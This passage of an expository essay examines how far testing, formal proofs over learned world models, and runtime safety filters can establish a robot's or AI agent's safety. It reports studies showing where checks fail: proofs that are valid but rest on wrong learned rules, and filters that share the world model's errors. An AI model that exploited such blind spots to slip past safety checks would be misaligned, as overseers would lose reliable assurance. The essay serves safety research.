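Engineers could try to find the error in advance by testing. If each trial fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. This drops to 5 per cent when $p$ is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost 3, which gives the limit of $3/n$ used for redaction tools and ice tests. After 1,000 safe steps, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.3 per cent per step. But at that rate, there would still be a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 steps.

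Someone who starts with no opinion about $p$, treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, gets a less alarming but still modest answer. The chance of $n$ more safe steps after $n$ safe ones is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{2n}\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{n+1}{2n+1},$$

or about one half. So a robot with nothing but 1,000 safe steps to its credit has roughly an even chance of managing another 1,000.

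Butler and Finelli consider a life-critical system that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions. Its average time to failure has to be about 10 billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still expect to wait 114 years.

They also examined the method the commenter's hope depends on, testing a program and repairing it each time it fails. They used data from six programs that Nagel and Skrivan had tested and repaired this way. The first version of one program failed on 98 per cent of inputs. The first repair cut this to 11 per cent, while the fifth lowered it only from 0.12 to 0.08 per cent. If the trend continued, and the program handled one input a minute, engineers would have to remove 17 bugs to get below one failure in a billion hours. Finding the last bug alone would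 take about 22 billion test cases, or 42 years of testing at a thousand times normal speed. For the other programs, the figure was between 19 and 66 years.

Repairs become slower because common bugs are found first. The commenter may therefore be right about most bugs but wrong about the ones that matter over a billion rewrites. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, likewise conclude that models of how software improves with repair can't remove the need for excessive testing.

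Backup programs don't remove the need for extensive testing. Suppose three versions of a program each fail once in a million runs, the system fails only if at least two fail together, and they run once a second for an hour. If their failures are independent, the risk of a system failure during that hour is about 1 in 100 million. Butler and Finelli say that without independence it could be as high as about 1 in 100. To show that the system fails less than once in a billion runs, engineers have to show that each pair of versions fails together less often than that, which takes as much testing as they had hoped to avoid.

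In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered whether other evidence, such as good engineering practice or knowledge of how a system's parts fail, could fill the gap. They concluded that combining this evidence with test results raises the level of dependability that engineers can justify, but not by enough. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recall that they did this work because some systems were required to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour or per cycle. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest".

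### Assuming the worst about what the tests have missed

The table for the lake gave an encouraging result because it assumed that $r$ was 1 per cent, but the engineers may have no good reason for that figure. Conservative Bayesian inference can be used when, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains, the evidence justifies only part of a prior. It considers every prior that agrees with that part, updates each on the test results, and reports the least favourable answer.

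Suppose the engineers will commit themselves only to a 99 per cent chance that the ice model is right, in which case steps never fail. They say nothing about $r$ if it is wrong. If the robot has taken $n$ safe steps and wants to take $m$ more, its risk is at most

$$\max_r \frac{0.01\,(1-r)^n\big(1-(1-r)^m\big)}{0.99 + 0.01\,(1-r)^n}.$$

| Safe steps so far | Highest possible risk over the next 1,000 |
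|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.25% |
| 10,000 | 0.035% |
| 100,000 | 0.0037% |

After 1,000 safe steps, the worst case is ice that breaks about once in 1,400 steps. If the engineers had known that $r$ was 1 per cent, the same 1,000 steps would have cut the chance of salt to less than one in two million. Much of the reassurance from the first table therefore came from the assumption about $r$ rather than the robot's record. Still, a long safe record lowers the minimum risk even in the worst case.

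The answer becomes less pessimistic as the engineers justify more of their beliefs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) reports that it approaches the ordinary Bayesian answer as the partial prior approaches a complete one. But the calculation above treats every step as an independent trial on the kind of ice that the robot will meet later. The engineers could enter a thousand steps around one sturdy patch near the shore into the formula and learn very little from them. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) addresses the related problem of tests that depend on one another, but no method of handling that dependence can provide evidence about a thaw that hasn't happened.

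### Valid proofs about a world learned by playing

Nobody has a complete list of a real lake's true rules to compare the model with. A computer game has such a list, so researchers can measure how often a valid proof about a learned model is also true of the game. Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Algebraic World Model* using ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games that come with no instructions about the rules or the goal.

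In their system, also called the Algebraic World Model, a language model explores a game and writes its guesses about the rules as small Python programs. Every guess must agree with every recorded move before the model may act again. The model then merges overlapping guesses into a compact set of objects and rules, translates these into the proof language Lean, and tries to prove either that a level can be won or that it can't.

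For the main experiment, the researchers rearranged two levels of a game in which a block has to reach an exit on a limited budget. Each move or click uses one unit, casting a spell uses an extra unit, picking up fuel gives back ten, and the winning move uses none. The spells shrink or enlarge the block, teleport it or fire a shot. The researchers searched the game's own program exhaustively and found that winning requires a budget of 19 on level 4 and 36 on level 5. They then set the budgets to 18 and 35, so neither level could be won.

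A proof that no sequence of moves wins has the same form as a proof that no sequence of actions ends in an accident. Both have to cover every sequence, including those nobody has tried. The researchers ran the system three times on each level, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. For comparison, they gave Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same games with ordinary coding tools. Each run had up to eight attempts.

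| Agent | Runs with a valid impossibility proof | Right minimum cost at first | Right minimum cost after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebraic World Model | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 alone | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

The proofs column makes the new system look better than it should, because the researchers requested Lean proofs after each attempt only in that system's runs. Comparing costs is fairer, although there were only six runs per agent.

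The two wrong minimums are the most interesting result for safety checks that share a model. One run proved a minimum of 20 for level 4, where the true figure is 19, and another proved 47 for level 5, where it is 36. Lean accepted both proofs, which were valid under the rules the agent had written down, but those rules were too restrictive. On level 4, the agent hadn't realised that the block can collect fuel by growing onto it. On level 5, terrain had blocked a shot, but the agent thought the shot had missed because its range was limited.

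Both runs were still right that the levels couldn't be won, since the budgets were lower than the true costs. But with a budget of 19 on level 4, the first model would have supported a valid proof that winning was impossible, even though the level could be won. If winning stood for an accident, the checker would have declared the system safe. In their instructions to the agent, the researchers call a model stricter than the game "the dangerous direction". Requiring every guess to fit the record gives little protection here, because a guess can fit every recorded move and still be wrong about a move that nobody has made.

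The researchers then gave these two runs a hint that the game could be won at a lower cost, without stating that cost or which rule was wrong. Within four more attempts, both runs had found and corrected the faulty rule and proved the right bound. (The run on level 5 reported 37 because it counted the free winning move as one unit, and the researchers accepted this as correct.) The researchers gave the same hint to the baseline runs with wrong costs. GPT-6 Astra corrected both of its figures, without proofs, and Opus 5.5 corrected neither.

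These repairs partly support the first commenter's optimism. The system could fix its model once it was told that something was wrong, but the people who told it had already searched the entire game, including more than 900,000 positions on level 4. For the robot, the equivalent would be a message saying that the ice will break somewhere on its approved route.

### When a proof carries over to the world

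Pan and colleagues also work out that an impossibility proof from a learned model holds in the real game if the model is a "sufficient cover", meaning that it can reproduce, step by step, every optimal winning sequence in the game. The model needn't get every move right. In these levels, the optimal sequences are the lowest-cost ones.

Suppose the model has no winning sequence but the game does. Then the game also has an optimal one. Since the model can reproduce it, the model has a winning sequence, which contradicts the assumption.

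This is a weaker requirement than the one in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, where a conservative world model would allow for everything that can happen. If the worst case for the robot is the shortest way of falling in, the model has to include the shortest routes into the water but can be wrong about longer ones. The fresh-water model fails even this test on a salt lake, because the robot can fall in at patches where the model predicts the ice will hold.

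The condition is hard to check because knowing that a model includes every optimal way to win requires knowing something about the optimal ways to win, which is what the proof was supposed to settle. Pan and colleagues avoided this problem by using the game's own program to generate every move possible within the budget and testing each proof's conditions on those moves. For the two wrong models, they used the repaired versions. Five of the six proofs carried over to the real game, some only after the researchers added moves that the models lacked.

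The sixth had the right minimum cost for level 4, 19, from the start. But its model let the block collect fuel in places where the game doesn't and left out a refund elsewhere, so the proof behind the figure didn't hold for the game. Even an exactly correct prediction is therefore weak evidence that the proof behind it holds in the world.

### Searching for planted errors

Nobody can generate every possible move on a lake, so engineers would have to search for errors selectively. A proof narrows the search because its conclusion depends only on certain rules. To test whether this helps, Pan and colleagues took accurate models of the two levels and altered one rule at a time, making 14 faulty models of level 4 and 7 of level 5. They gave Opus 5.5 a faulty model, a valid proof based on it, and access to the game. Opus 5.5 had 50 actions on level 4 and 5,000 on level 5 to find a real move whose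 result differed from the model's prediction. They ran each case three times.

| What the agent knew | Errors exposed on level 4 | Errors exposed on level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random moves) | 12 of 42 | 0 of 21 |
| The rules and the evidence for each | 16 of 42 | 1 of 21 |
| Also which rules the proof used | 29 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Which rule was wrong | 30 of 42 | 5 of 21 |

On level 4, the list of rules helped agents almost as much as being told the answer. On 12 models without a planted error, agents with the list raised no false alarms, while those without it raised about one in every three runs. Without the list, a capable agent that could read the whole model did only slightly better than one making random moves.

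The results on level 5 were less encouraging, because even when the agent knew exactly which rule was wrong, it exposed the error in fewer than a quarter of runs. Over both levels, agents with the list named the faulty rule in 50 of 63 runs but found a move that proved it wrong in only 32. To expose a faulty rule, an agent has to bring about a situation in which the rule gives a wrong prediction, and on a complicated level that may take a long series of correct moves. An engineer who suspected the ice formula would have the same trouble if the formula went wrong only in a thaw.

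The choice of planted errors also made the test easier. Each was a false version of a rule already in the model, and the researchers had chosen errors that changed the minimum cost. A missing rule can't appear in a list of the rules behind a proof. In separate tests, the researchers planted 18 faulty rules in models and checked the resulting proofs. Lean and a simpler Python checker each caught all 12 invalid proofs but none of the 18 faulty rules.

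The explicit rules were better at detecting that the world had changed. Pan and colleagues took the finished rules for another game and secretly altered what a click does. All 4,031 moves they then observed contradicted the rules. For a third game they rearranged the board but kept the mechanics, and the rules correctly predicted all 4,160 results. The rules could therefore distinguish new mechanics from a new layout, at least when the change in mechanics was large. Each click in the altered game changed 110 or 146 cells instead of 38. Li's classifiers gave a similarly clear warning when he moved them to a different dataset. Neither result shows that a system would detect a slight change, such as a little salt.

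### Comparing each prediction with what happens

Pan and colleagues' agents searched for errors. A robot can instead watch for them while it works, by comparing its model's predictions with what its cameras show. Cao and Bansal (2026) built a safety filter on this idea in *When World Models Lie*. The filter lets the robot's ordinary controller act until an action looks too risky, then switches to a backup controller trained to keep the robot safe.

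The filter's world model is a neural network that represents the scene as a list of numbers, the latent state. At each step it predicts the next state, $\hat z_t$. After the robot moves, a second network, the encoder, works out the state $z_t$ from the new camera images. The prediction error is the distance between the two:

$$e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t \rVert.$$

A third network gives each state a safety value $V(z)$, which measures how close to failure the robot would come from there even if it did its best to stay safe. Below zero, failure is unavoidable. Since this network learned from the world model's predictions, it can inherit the model's mistakes. Cao and Bansal therefore don't rely on the value at the predicted state alone. They take the lowest value within a radius $q_t$ of it:

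$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min_{\lVert z - \hat z_{t+1}\rVert \le q_{t+1}} V(z).$$

If this worst-case value falls to a set threshold, the backup controller takes over. The radius comes from a method called adaptive conformal inference. It is wide enough to cover a share $1-\alpha_t$ of the errors seen so far, and the share changes after every step:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{miss}_t),$$

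where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the latest error was larger than the radius and 0 otherwise. With the settings in the experiments, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, each miss raises the share to be covered by 4 percentage points and each hit lowers it by 1. A run of bad predictions quickly widens the radius and makes the robot cautious, while good ones slowly relax it. There is also an upper limit on the radius, and the filter starts there because it has no data yet.

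In a simulated test, a car that had learned to drive on ordinary ground entered a slippery zone where it moved one and a half times as fast. The prediction error jumped at once, and the filter steered the car away from an obstacle. With two rival methods, which checked for errors inside the model instead of comparing its predictions with what actually happened, the car crashed. One measures how much several predictions disagree, but they kept agreeing because they were all wrong in the same way. The other checks whether the safety values are consistent with one another, which they were, since they all came from the same mistaken model.

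On a real robot arm, the researchers replayed 20 failed and 20 successful attempts to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They tested each attempt with four methods under three conditions, for 480 runs in all. When the model received out-of-date camera images, the new filter rescued twice as many of the failed throws as the next-best method. When a sudden jerk threw the tomato out, the new filter and the method based on disagreement both rescued many throws, and the other two rescued few.

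In another simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. After the researchers disturbed the world model, the arm completed the task most often with the new filter. It knocked the vase over least often with the method based on disagreement, but largely because it kept stopping before it finished.

Cao and Bansal say plainly that their filter is reactive and gives no formal guarantee of safety. They do prove a limit on how often the error exceeds the radius. With the settings for the arm and globe, the share of such steps in a run of length $T$ is, with 95 per cent probability, at most

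$$0.2 + 0.1 + \frac{17}{T}.$$

For 1,000 steps this allows 317 misses, and the theorem doesn't rule out misses on the dangerous steps. It also assumes that the run resembles those used to set the upper limit on the radius. If the world has changed so much that errors exceed this limit, the radius stops growing when the robot most needs a larger one.

The filter also depends on its encoder, which estimates the current state from both the prediction and the camera images, so a mistaken prediction may bias the measurement meant to detect the mistake. Searching near the predicted state helps only if the safety network gives some nearby state a low value. If the network never learned that ice of this thickness can break, it may rate every state within the radius as safe.

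The robot on the lake could measure how far the ice sags under its front foot before it shifts its weight. If salt ice sags more than the model predicts, the robot would detect the error while it can still step back. But if the model predicts the sag correctly and is wrong only about the load at which the ice breaks, the measured error would stay near zero until the robot falls in.

### Will the warning come before the accident?

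Whether detection helps depends on a race. Suppose that at each step on salt ice the robot gets a harmless warning with probability $w$, such as an unexpected sag, and falls through with probability $r$. If it turns back safely at the first warning, the chance that the accident comes first on a long run is

$$\frac{r}{r+w}.$$

The risk floor is then $q$ times this fraction instead of $q$.

| Chance of a warning per step | Accident comes first on a salt lake | Risk floor over 1,000 steps |
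|---|---|---|
| 0% | almost 100% | 1% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 0.09% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 0.02% |

Warnings help most when there are many of them for each accident, even if accidents are common. This is why near misses matter much more than safe steps. The robot's 500 safe steps lowered the engineers' belief in salt but not the total risk, whereas one warning for every accident would halve the floor.

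The robot also needs a safe way back after a warning. If turning back takes it across ten more untested patches of salt ice, it has a 9.6 per cent chance of falling in on the way. With a 10 per cent chance of a warning per step, its total risk of falling in on a salt lake is about 18 per cent, nearly double the figure in the table. False alarms also limit the method. A detector that goes off once in 1,000 steps on sound ice would turn the robot back on 63 per cent of fresh lakes.

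Engineers would need to measure $w$ and $r$ for the same errors to settle whether detection comes in time for a particular system. They would have to do this on the actions that the system chooses, because a search that favours the model's mistakes can raise $r$ without raising $w$. Pan and colleagues' planted errors show how often an agent can expose an error when it does nothing else, but not whether it would have come to harm first. On level 4, agents with the list of rules took a median of 27 actions to expose an error, and the shortest winning route also takes 27 actions. Cao and Bansal's replays come closer to such a test, because a throw counts as rescued only if the warning came early enough. However, the failures in those replays came from sudden jerks, stale images and ordinary prediction mistakes, most of which disturb what the cameras see before the tomato lands on the floor.

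A fuller experiment would plant errors of many sizes, including some that affect only the final break, and record for each whether the first visible discrepancy came before the accident and, if so, by how many steps. For dormant errors, $w$ is zero until conditions change, and the first warning may come too late to help. Engineers can find these errors only by creating those conditions themselves, for instance by warming a tank of ice from the lake and loading it until it breaks.
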